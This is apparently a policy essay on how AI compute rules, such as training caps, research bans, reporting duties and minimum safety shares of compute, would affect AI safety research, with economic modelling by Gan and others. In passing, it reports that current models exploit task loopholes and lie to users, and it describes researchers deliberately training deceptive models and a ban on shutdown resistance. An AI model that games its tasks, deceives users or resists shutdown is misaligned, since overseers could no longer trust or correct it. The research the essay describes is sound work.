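Restrictive proposals provoke opposition. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Trump dismissed the many calls for a slowdown as "negative forces", according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. AI companies had already been organising against regulation for some time. Lau, Tolentino and Lennett (2025) report in *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the political fund Leading the Future had raised over $100 million to oppose state AI rules and support friendly candidates.

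The White House has also opposed much milder proposals. In February 2026 it told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia. The bill used a threshold of 10^26 operations and would mainly have required safety plans and incident reports from large developers. It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. If a reporting bill can provoke that reaction, campaigners may not gain much goodwill by asking for less.

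But the objection holds only if these opponents also turn against research, and there is little sign of that. The Science Committee's Republicans voted unanimously for the standards centre four months after the White House attacked the Utah bill. They voted before Trump's remark in September, so their votes aren't evidence of how he would treat a research bill now. A floor vote would be a better test.

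Trump's hostility also depends on whose AI a rule would restrain. His administration rejected a slowdown at home but helped write compute rules aimed at China. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports that the White House added provisions on Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act, although it hadn't endorsed the bill.

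Voters don't seem to be punishing politicians for wanting to regulate AI. Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in his June primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), though many things can affect a single local race. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. We can't tell from the poll whether they wanted compute thresholds, cheaper electricity or something else, but it suggests that attention to AI is growing.

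Public attention may not help safety research much. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rises when campaigners talk about nearby harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public pressure. A voter who is angry about job losses might support a law on reporting or data centres, but is less likely to demand funding for interpretability research.

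National security has been a far more effective argument for chip rules. It brought in Republicans such as Banks and Ricketts alongside Democrats such as Warren, and it also influenced Nvidia. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but days before the December hearing, Nvidia announced it would require some overseas cloud companies to use software that can report its chips' locations. Many supporters of these rules care mainly about China, so they probably wouldn't have spent their time on alignment research otherwise.

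But the same argument can hurt other safety work. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat whose priority is catastrophic risk, told an industry conference that the argument he hears against safety rules is competition with China. Each time campaigners for chip controls describe AI as a race that America must win, they make it easier to oppose anything that might slow American companies down. Liccardo wants to let American labs and universities work with Chinese ones on safety tests and verification methods. A worldwide cap on training would also need cooperation from Beijing, which has repeatedly denounced the three chip bills.

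## Can compute rules restrict the research that safety depends on?

A compute rule can restrict safety research without taking any money, staff or attention from it. A cap on training might stop researchers from experimenting on the models that matter most. A ban on dangerous research might accidentally cover safety work, and compliance might take up the time of a company's safety staff. These effects all lower k, the term in the earlier algebra for the policy's effect on the research that continues, and could make it negative.

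### Why a pause might stall alignment research

The machine learning researcher Nora Belrose (2023) argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* that alignment research needs capable models. Engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time, so they watch what it does, change it and look again. Belrose thinks alignment works the same way, and that a pause would disrupt this process by limiting researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. She believed developers could already align GPT-4 fairly well, so researchers had little left to learn from it.

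Belrose points to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to experiment on. They mostly wrote theory, argued on forums and ran toy experiments. Belrose thinks this work did little good and may have done harm by spreading misleading ideas, and she cites MIRI's own admission that its research had failed. Progress came later, she says, when developers learned to turn hard-to-control language models into helpful assistants by training them on people's ratings of their answers. That method also made the models more useful, which suggests to her that alignment can't advance far unless capability research does too.

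She also predicts that governments would make safety researchers seek approval, in case their work made AI more capable, and would slow them down much as drug regulators slow medical research. She worries about the end of a pause too. If chip performance per dollar kept doubling every 2.5 years, as it did from 2006 to 2021, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing after a ten-year pause. Developers could then train far stronger models almost at once, leaving safety researchers little time to study each one.

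The history is weaker evidence about research under a pause than it seems, because alignment researchers before 2020 had no capable models, whereas researchers under a pause would keep every existing model. The field was also much smaller then. Belrose herself stresses that researchers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. They could keep doing that during a pause.

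Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made a similar point in *We're not ready* (2023). He thought people could already learn "a huge amount" about alignment from existing models, and that a modestly larger model might be capable of causing a catastrophe. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* called the claim that alignment research needs larger models "suspect". In a note added to the post, Belrose gives other reasons for opposing a pause: a global one probably isn't achievable, and the institutions needed to enforce it could lead to permanent tyranny.

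Later models partly support her view. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, write that current models tend to exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, especially reasoning models, which came after GPT-4. A pause in 2023 would have kept researchers from studying those models, but it would also have kept the problem from arising.

Belrose and the supporters of a halt both think that more capable models bring new alignment problems. Belrose concludes that researchers should encounter those problems gradually, on models that are each a little stronger than the last. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity couldn't recover from a failure. If they're right, nobody should yet run the experiments that a cap prevents.

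### Which experiments need a frontier model

Much safety research needs access to a frontier model, but far less of it requires anyone to train a new one. Evaluators are the clearest example, because they test models that have already been trained. They have to test the newest ones, whose abilities nobody knows yet, so a cap on training would leave them with fewer new models to test and more time for each.

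Interpretability researchers need a model's weights (its internal numbers), which leading companies rarely share with outsiders. Most outsiders therefore use open models, whose weights anyone can download. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025, many of them open. Researchers could still use those open models under a training cap at that level.

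Compute rules are more likely to restrict people who develop new training methods. They can test ideas on small models with little compute, as Anthropic did when copies of Claude worked on weak-to-strong supervision, but the gains from that work disappeared in production. The follow-up's methods carried over to somewhat larger models, but a frontier model is much larger still.

A laboratory might try 100 ideas on small models, find that five work, and then find that only two of those five work on a frontier model. Under a cap that rules out the larger training runs, it could still do 100 of the 105 experiments, but it wouldn't know which two ideas to trust. The cap would block about 5% of the experiments. The practical loss would be much larger, because developers need the blocked experiments to decide what to use.

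That loss matters a great deal when the cap ends, but less while it holds, since nobody is then building the larger models that the methods are for. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift their restrictions once alignment researchers have a several-year record of solving alignment problems. Some of that record would have to come from models near the cap. Governments could then raise the cap in steps, so that researchers could check their methods on a slightly larger model each time. Belrose doubts that governments would manage such a careful exit, and expects a rushed or haphazard one after a political fight with little connection to the state of the research.

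### How tight a cap has to be

There is no good public count of how much compute safety experiments use, but Barnett (2025) provides one for the neighbouring field of algorithmic innovation. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* lists 36 improvements that the developers of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, used in the first stage of training. For each improvement, Barnett added up the operations in all the experiments that the original paper reported and estimated the speed of the hardware. He then asked how many of the improvements researchers could still have made under various compute caps.

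Either a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or a limit of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of the 36 improvements. The experiments behind the transformer, the design that nearly all large language models use, took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine. Nine of the improvements needed almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, although some of those nine needed many chips for a short test.

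If safety experiments are about as large as these, most of them would fit under any cap that governments are likely to consider. The transformer experiments took one 250th of 10^22 operations, the level at which Scher and colleagues would start to require approval. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further, can be similarly small. As a rough rule, it takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, in the training data. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens therefore takes about 4 × 10^19 operations. A researcher could use more than 200 times as much data before needing permission.

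Barnett's totals probably understate how much compute researchers need. They leave out failed experiments that never reached a paper, and often the later large-scale checks, which a cap is most likely to block. They also cover only the first stage of training, while many alignment methods are applied afterwards. But researchers who are short of compute would presumably waste less of it.

The need for compute is also growing. Among improvements that used a significant number of operations, the total rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median would reach 10^24 operations in 2028, and the median hardware would be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. The proposed cap of 10^24 operations might start to affect ordinary research somewhat after that, because Barnett's totals combine many training runs and the cap applies to each run separately.

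Barnett's result is a problem for anyone who wants to stop progress with a cap alone. A cap loose enough to allow most safety experiments also allows most research on better algorithms, and better algorithms eventually make the cap useless. Barnett concludes that governments would need to combine caps with other measures. The MIRI draft agreement, which he co-wrote, adds a ban on certain kinds of research. Such a ban puts safety research at greater risk than the cap does, because it restricts experiments by subject, and safety research and capability research often use the same methods.

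### From reporting duties to research bans

Reporting rules barely restrict researchers. The EU, California, New York and Illinois rules let a company train a model of any size as long as it meets the resulting duties. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act also exempts models that developers build solely for scientific research. According to Kaplan, the American thresholds of 10^26 operations don't cover most of the Claude models released in 2026. S. 2938, a Senate bill on testing advanced AI, would have the same gap, because its threshold is also 10^26, according to Congress Docket.

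Even so, a badly worded reporting rule could discourage safety research. S. 2938 counts "scheming behavior", and attempts at it, as an adverse incident. Safety researchers sometimes provoke scheming on purpose, to find out when it happens and whether they can detect it. A law should distinguish these experiments from accidents, or companies will have a reason to run fewer experiments.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. Companies would then submit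 plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Some Claude models could fall on either side of that line. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be exempt from California's definition of a frontier model but subject to the pause, while one trained with 8 × 10^24 would be exempt from both. Kaplan's statement is consistent with either figure. Belrose predicted that developers would respond to a pause by building models that stayed just within the legal definition and used resources more efficiently. Safety researchers could study those models, so the pause would restrict safety research less than its supporters or critics might think. It would also restrict capability research less.

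The bill's ban on certain AI capabilities may hinder safety research more than its pause. Roll Call reports that the bill bans AI systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans and to modify their own functions. Researchers often train a small model to deceive people, then test whether their methods can detect or remove the deception. If the ban covers models of any size, such a model could be illegal however little compute it took to train.

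Automated safety research could face a similar problem. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar said the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. In the press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, he says the bill would immediately halt AI's capacity "to develop new AI instead of humans". Nine copies of Claude that invented training methods and tried them on small models were doing alignment research, but they were also developing AI.

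The sponsors define superintelligence in two different ways, which adds to the uncertainty. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. The press release says the system has to exceed human performance across most domains. The summary's wording might cover models that companies already have. The new department would supervise the destruction of any system it classed as superintelligent, so a safety team could lose the model it was studying.

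Sanders and Casar mention no exemption for safety research in the summary or the release. The department could create one when it wrote its rules, and it would need safety researchers' help anyway, because one of its tasks is to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Until there was an exemption, a university researcher who wasn't sure whether an experiment was legal would probably drop it.

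Some people who do this work still think the bill is worth the risk. In an Associated Press report on the Boston 25 News site, a supporter from OpenAI's Safety Systems group said people "shouldn't be playing such games" with superintelligence. The bill is still in committee, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January.

Scher and colleagues set lower limits in their draft agreement, but they say more about what researchers could do. They would cap new training at 10^24 operations and additional training of existing models at 10^23. By the rule of thumb above, a model with a trillion parameters could still be trained on about 17 billion more tokens. Anyone could run an experiment below 10^22 operations without asking permission. Larger models would have to be in a monitored facility, because researchers could keep only 16 H100s elsewhere. Those have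 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, and a trillion-parameter model takes up about 1,000 before training begins.

For a training run between the approval threshold and the cap, a researcher would have to hand over the training code and give officials access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing. The run could use only techniques from an approved list, which is a serious problem for alignment research because a new alignment method won't be on it. Officials could also pause a run if the model showed worrying behaviour, which some safety experiments are meant to produce.

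Interpretability research would be less restricted, because Scher and colleagues define the methods they want to control as ones that change a model's parameters, and interpretability researchers usually only read them. The agreement would also let its technical body grant exemptions, even above the cap, for "safety evaluations", medical technology and other work that its director considers safe. The United States and China could each veto an exemption, so safety research that needed one would depend on the judgment of a few officials and on relations between two governments that distrust each other.

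The table compares how each design would treat different experiments.

| Experiment | Reporting rules | Sanders–Casar bill | MIRI draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing an existing model | Allowed | Allowed unless the model itself is banned | Allowed, but large models only in monitored facilities |
| Training with under 10^22 operations | Allowed | Allowed unless the model has a banned ability | Allowed |
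| Further training of an existing model with 10^22 to 10^23 operations | Allowed | Unclear if the original model is above 10^25 | Needs approval |
| New model with 10^24 to 10^25 operations | Allowed | Allowed unless it has a banned ability | Banned without an exemption |
| New model above 10^25 operations | Allowed, with legal duties | Paused until the rules are ready | Banned without an exemption |

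Sanders and Casar could remove much of the risk to safety research by adding a few sentences that protect small experiments on deception and self-modification. An exemption is harder to write into the MIRI draft, because Scher and colleagues fear that one new training method could undo years of restrictions. They cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given capability about sevenfold. An alignment researcher might discover a similar improvement by accident, and a developer might label capability research as alignment work to get it approved. Scher and colleagues admit that their research ban may have to be "somewhat broad within AI", so they accept losing some safety research to make the ban enforceable.

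### What compliance costs, and who does it

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), Scott Alexander estimates the cost of lighter rules like California's and New York's, which require the largest companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. The nonprofits METR and Apollo Research already run similar tests, and he puts their yearly budgets at about $5 million and $15 million. Allowing for higher salaries, he guesses that a large company would spend $25 million on testing. He expects training GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion, so testing would add about 0.1% to that cost.

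People at AI companies told Alexander that the real cost of regulation came mostly from complexity, staff time and delay, and suggested it was 1% of the training cost rather than 0.1%. He thinks that outside audits and location checks on chips, which he expects safety advocates to ask for next, might add another 1%.

These percentages depend heavily on the cost of training, and Kaplan's statement suggests that a single run may cost much less than $25 billion. An H100 performs at most about 989 trillion operations a second. At 40% of that speed and an assumed price of $2 an hour for each chip, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. Spending $25 million on testing would add 18% to that. The full cost of developing a model also includes salaries and failed experiments, so testing's share of the total is probably well below 18%, but it could easily be above 0.1%.

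For safety research, the dollar amount of compliance costs matters more than the percentage. At 1% of $25 billion, compliance would cost $250 million. A company of that size could afford this, but it is more than the $157 million that Coefficient Giving spent on technical safety grants in 2025. Taking even a tenth of it, $25 million, from a company's safety budget would be a noticeable cut.

There seem to be no public figures on who does the compliance work under the EU, California and New York rules, but the duties give some clues. Lawyers and policy staff can write most of a published safety plan and set up a whistleblower channel. Testing a model for dangerous abilities and answering detailed questions from the EU's AI Office take people who can run evaluations. They are often the same people who would otherwise be designing better evaluations.

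Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers and a new law takes up a tenth of their time. The company loses the work of ten researchers unless it hires more people. If the law requires only tests that the company would have run anyway, the company loses almost nothing. Most leading companies tested their models for dangerous abilities before any law required it, so the loss is probably closer to zero than to ten researchers. The exception is routine repetition, because a researcher who runs the same biology test on every minor release produces a record for the regulator but learns very little.

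Companies could settle the question by publishing how many hours their safety researchers spend on legal duties and how many other people they have hired for those duties. Regulators could reduce the burden by accepting one set of test results for several laws.

Alexander argues that modest rules might protect the industry from much harsher ones, because governments overreact after a catastrophe, as they did with air travel after September 11. The same argument applies to safety research, because legislators who write a ban in the weeks after a disaster are unlikely to spend much time on exemptions for people who train deceptive models to study them.

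## Can compute rules move computing power into safety research?

A cap on training can stop safety researchers from running some experiments, but a rule on how companies divide their compute could give those researchers far more chips than they have now. In the earlier algebra, k would be positive, perhaps by enough to outweigh the money and staff used to campaign for the rule. None of the thresholds and bills discussed so far require a minimum share of compute for safety, so the evidence comes from companies' own figures, proposals and economic models.

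### How AI companies divide their chips

In an AI company, safety research competes for chips with capability research and external inference (running finished models for paying customers). Anthropic described its compute as "a single, fungible pool" in the registration statement it filed before selling shares to the public, which Gan (2026) quotes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. But some chips are harder to move. Cloud partners such as Amazon and Google also host OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and the developers may not be able to switch that capacity to research, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

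Gan cites estimates that research accounted for about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, and about 60% of Anthropic's in 2025. According to Anthropic's filing, paying customers accounted for at most 38% of its compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, internal use and free users.

Safety research gets a small part of this computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to the problem of aligning superintelligent AI. The pledged amount was fixed, but Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's data-centre capacity tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, so 20% of the 2023 amount would have been about 2% of the 2025 amount. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, and Jan Leike, who had co-led it, said when he left that it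 had sometimes struggled to get compute.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measurement rather than a pledge. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* included a snapshot of how the company allocates compute, and announced that outside evaluators working inside the company would monitor such figures. The 6% safety share of research compute mentioned earlier comes from this snapshot, which covers 13 to 20 July, according to Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה*, a Hebrew news report. For research that AI systems carried out, the safety share was about 12%. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, adds that Anthropic counted work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally, so 6% is a conservative figure.

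If Anthropic used all its compute for either research or serving paying customers, the 6% of research compute that went to safety was about 4% of its total compute. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, so at that rate its safety compute cost very roughly $240 million that quarter. Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants came to $157 million in all of 2025. A small change in how one company allocates its compute could therefore affect safety research more than a large change in a foundation's budget.

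For comparison, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Institute for Progress breaks their case into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and the option of slowing down is a good response. It found decent evidence for the first claim and mostly qualitative arguments for the other two. The signatories didn't say what should happen to the chips that a slowdown would free up.

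About a week later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested what it called tentative answers. The simplest is a temporary pause, in which companies spend all their compute on external inference. Another would bar companies from using any model less than about nine months old to help with AI research. The group considers a limit on risk best in principle, with independent assessors estimating each company's chance of causing a catastrophe. The option that would directly give safety researchers more compute is a pair of minimum shares.

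Each company would have to use at least, say, 70% of its compute for external inference and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for capability research. If a company with 1,000 chips divided them as Anthropic did in early 2026, at most 270 would serve paying customers and about 40 would be used for safety research. The minimum shares would raise those numbers to 700 and 250. Nearly all the additional chips would have to come from capability research, internal use and free users.

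The customer share is the easier one to audit. Outside auditors would have the same access as a trusted employee and would check that the inference a company reports as customer use really is for outsiders. The main loophole is that an outside firm could use the company's models to generate training data and sell it back to the company. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. It thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough if the penalties were harsh.

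The safety share is harder to audit, because most research advances both safety and capability and the company understands its own research better than any auditor does. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results of all research done on their safety chips. A company could still use those chips for capability research, but it would pay their full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. Auditors would then mostly need to check that the work had been published, which is much simpler than deciding what the work was for.

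Publication could also make the safety research worse. The most useful experiments often involve the code and training methods of a company's best models, and a company that has to publish them may prefer to experiment on something less relevant. The AI Futures Project suggests several steps to limit this problem:

- The minimum starts at about 5%, low enough that little harm would follow if companies spent all of it on capability research.
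- Companies publish all results and all code, except for types of code that the auditors have agreed to exempt, such as code that reveals a model's design.
- Researchers can ask the auditors to keep more of a particular project secret, but the auditors make sure that any advance in capability is published.
- The government raises the minimum towards 25% once the arrangement produces safety research without much capability research.

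A company could also meet the minimum by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits. This would help researchers who can't afford large experiments, and it would reduce the labelling problem because the company wouldn't choose the experiments.

The group also sees a competitive alternative to publication, in which auditors judge directly whether work is safety research and estimate how much the company gains from any capability insights. This would let researchers keep sensitive code private, but it would require the judgments that publication was meant to avoid.

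The full 70% and 25% shares are meant for roughly the point when AI can take over all software engineering. Group members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. The group would like to pilot a safety minimum of 5–20% before then. A 5% minimum would change little at Anthropic if its July figures are typical, so a pilot at that level would mainly test the auditing.

### Reallocation only after a warning sign

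The Institute for Progress would make any such shift conditional. The government would first identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff out of that research. They could go to customers and new applications of AI, or to work that makes further automation safer. That work includes safety research on the models themselves and resilience measures like those Narayanan and Kapoor favour.

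The AI Futures Project wants to start moving compute now, partly to gain practice, while the Institute for Progress wants evidence of danger first. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the institute say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, especially if the government regulates badly. They would spend the time before any threshold is reached on preparation, such as better measurements and a larger budget for CAISI.

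The conditional version sets no minimum for safety, which is a bigger drawback for safety research than the delay. A company that crossed a threshold could satisfy the government by giving every freed chip to paying customers, and that would probably be more profitable than using the chips for safety research. Safety researchers would benefit somewhat from the slower pace, but they might not get any more compute.

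The voluntary commitments so far have the same gap. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord promising to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, with independent auditors and oversight by a board committee. Gan points out that the accord reserves no compute for safety research. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that Anthropic's examples of possible limits included reserving resources for safety work.

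### What extra safety compute could achieve

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a mathematical model of this choice. It covers the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. Under the starting allocation, 50% of compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and the period lasts 18 months. Total compute doubles every six months.

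Write x for the share of compute in capability research, s for the share in safety research, and K for total compute. F is capability, which runs from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. With Gan's baseline numbers and slightly simplified notation, the main equations are:

- Growth of F = φ(F) × √(xK)
- Growth of S = 0.086 × [½ + ½√(s / 0.05)] per month
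- Hazard = [h(F) + j(F) × growth of F] × e^(−S)

In the equation for capability, φ(F) is the productivity of research done with a model of capability F. It rises tenfold over the period because better models do research faster. Because of the square root, a company with half as many research chips does research at about 71% of the speed, not 50%.

In the equation for safety knowledge, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because a company learns something just from watching its models in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute used for safety research.

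Hazard is the monthly danger of permanently losing control of AI. The danger from each month spent with a model of capability F is h(F), and the danger from each step to a stronger model is j(F). Safety knowledge, S, reduces both by a factor of e^(−S). At the starting allocation, S reaches about 1.55 after 18 months, so the final hazard is about a fifth of what it would be without any safety knowledge (e^(−1.55) ≈ 0.21). If H is the total hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

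Suppose a regulator halves the capability research share to 25%. Research capacity, √(xK), falls to 71% of what it would have been, but still doubles every 12 months because compute doubles every six. At the original share, the research done in t months is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1, which reaches about 1.83 when the company finishes at 18 months. At 71% of the speed, the company finishes when 2^(t/12) − 1 reaches 1.83 × 1.41, or about 2.59. That takes 22.1 months, a delay of 4.1 months. Without any growth in compute, the delay would be 7.5 months. Growth shortens the delay because the slower company does more of its work later, when it has more chips.

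Gan then asks how far a regulator could lower the probability of catastrophe without customers losing more than 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period. If all the extra safety compute comes from customers and the shares stay constant, safety research can rise from 5% to about 15% of compute, and the probability falls from 75% to 58%. If safety research instead gets more than a third of compute at the start and less later, the probability falls to 51%. Knowledge gained early reduces the danger in every later month, and customers lose less from an early cut because there are fewer chips and the models are weaker.

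These percentages aren't forecasts. The 75% and the judgment that better safeguards could cut it to 40% both come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and uses it to set how productive safety research is. The result therefore depends on assuming that time spent on safety research helps a lot. If the probability starts at 25% instead and safety research is equally productive, the best rule of the same kind lowers it to 14%.

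The table shows the results when Gan changes the productivity of safety research but keeps the underlying dangers the same. In each case, safety research gets a constant 14.5% of compute, and the extra chips come from customers' share.

| Productivity of safety research | Catastrophe probability at the starting allocation | With 14.5% for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the baseline | 98% | 97% |
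| Half of the baseline | 94% | 88% |
| Baseline | 75% | 58% |
| One and a half times the baseline | 51% | 31% |

If safety research is only a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, nearly tripling its compute adds about one percentage point. This is the position of people, such as MIRI's staff, who doubt that current alignment research can succeed in time. They can support a halt to AI development and still see little value in a safety quota.

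The advice to spend early is also open to question. Gan's baseline assumes that better models make capability research ten times as productive but safety research no more productive. Jaffe and Sherburn find that leading models are rapidly getting better at choosing experiments, which suggests that safety research would speed up too. In Gan's model, spending later could be the better choice only if safety research productivity rises more than about threefold over the period. A threefold rise doesn't seem high for a period in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming the best experts.

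### Who should give up the chips?

Extra safety compute can come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research delays new models, while taking it from customers does not. The delay lets researchers learn more before each model, but it also keeps the company at each level of danger for longer. In Gan's baseline, the extra learning matters more, and taking a given share from capability research reduces the hazard by 25% more than taking it from customers.

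When capability research slows down, customers still lose out because they wait longer for better models and for the chips that the research would free up when it finished. Gan finds that the longer wait for chips determines which source of computing power involves the smaller loss.

If customers could immediately use every chip that capability research releases, their share of compute would rise from 45% to 95%, so any delay would deprive them of a lot of service. Taking chips from customers would then reduce total hazard by 0.084 per unit of service they lose, compared with only 0.062 for taking chips from capability research. If customers couldn't use any of the released chips, they would lose much less from a delay, and taking chips from capability research would reduce hazard by 0.111 per unit. The two options reduce hazard equally per unit of lost service when customers could use about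 63.5% of all compute at the end of the period.

The best source of extra safety compute also depends on how compute is divided at the start. When capability research has more than about 64% of it, taking compute from research sacrifices less than taking it from customers, regardless of how many released chips customers could use. According to Anthropic's filing, at least 73% of its 2026 compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that the extra safety compute should come from capability research. But that 73% includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%.

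Gan's answer depends partly on a value judgment about how much customers lose as their share of chips shrinks. Gan uses a square root to value the service, so taking chips from customers hurts more when they have few left. If the value fell more nearly in proportion to the chips, customers would be the less harmful source to take from, even when they couldn't use any released chips.

If the AI Futures Project's minimum shares were applied to Gan's allocation, capability research would fall from 50% of compute to 5%, safety research would gain 20 percentage points and customers would gain 25. The period would then last about 33 months instead of 18, according to Gan's equation for capability. That 15-month delay is longer than the 12 months Gan allows, a limit based on the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped.

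### Why cheaper chips might not help

A government could try to help safety research by making compute cheaper for everyone, for example through subsidies. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled what companies would do with it. Each developer in their model buys compute and divides it between performance, which helps it win a race, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt everyone. The equations for one developer are:

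- Performance = B × (performance compute)^β
- Safety = A × (safety compute)^α × performance^(−θ)

A and B are constants, and safety is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster. The exponents α and β measure how strongly compute affects safety and performance, respectively, and θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves.

Suppose α and β are both ½, and compute becomes so cheap that a developer uses four times as much for both performance and safety. Performance doubles. The extra safety compute alone would double safety, but the better performance divides it by 2^θ. If θ is 1, the two effects cancel. If θ is 2, safety falls by half, and if θ is ½, safety rises by about 41%.

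Real developers could also change how they divide their compute, so Jensen and colleagues calculated what each would do in response to the others. If the developers are identical, more expensive compute still makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. A tax on chips might therefore improve safety or reduce it, and so might a subsidy. Jensen and colleagues found far less research on how compute affects safety than on how it affects performance, so it's hard to say which case applies.

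A small subsidy for one developer can make a disaster more likely, because it intensifies the race. A very large one makes a disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. This assumes that the prize for winning is fixed, so a developer that is far ahead gains little from a still better model. Subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more cautious than its rivals often raised the risk.

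A minimum safety share avoids part of this problem because the developer no longer decides how much compute safety research gets. But the minimum may have to rise as models improve. In the example with θ equal to 2, safety fell by half even though safety research kept the same share of compute. A 25% quota could likewise become inadequate, even if every company obeyed it.

### How a safety quota could fail

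The simplest way to evade a quota is to relabel other research as safety research. Suppose that, beyond the 6% of its research compute that Anthropic counted as safety, another 10% had served safety and capability equally. Anthropic's rule would still give 6%, but a company that counted such work as safety would report 16% for the same use of compute. Anthropic produced its figure from best-effort labels for one week, and it says in its filing that it plans compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

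Publication removes much of the reason to relabel valuable capability research as safety research, but it doesn't make the published research useful. A company that wanted to keep its best researchers on new models could assign the safety chips to a small team and have it repeat routine tests that use large amounts of compute. Everything would be public, and the auditors would have no violation to report. Donating chips to outside researchers would help, since they have no reason to waste them.

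Even honest safety research can speed up capability research. When the AI Futures Project modelled its own proposal, it assumed that spending 25% of compute on safety research would advance capability as much as spending another 5% on capability research. This would double the effective capability share from 5% to 10%. By Gan's equation, the delay would then fall from about 15 months to about 10. Safety researchers would still have five times as much compute as before, but the shorter delay would give them less time to use it.

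Gan also tested how much a regulator loses by setting fixed shares before knowing how safety research works. When safety compute didn't advance capability, the loss added less than 0.3 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe with the baseline numbers, and at most about 1.1 points when Gan varied them. When a fifth of safety compute acted like capability compute, the loss reached 5.9 points even with the baseline numbers, because a regulator who had known about the smaller delay would have required more safety research. So it would be worth using a pilot to measure how much safety compute advances capability before the government fixes a permanent share.

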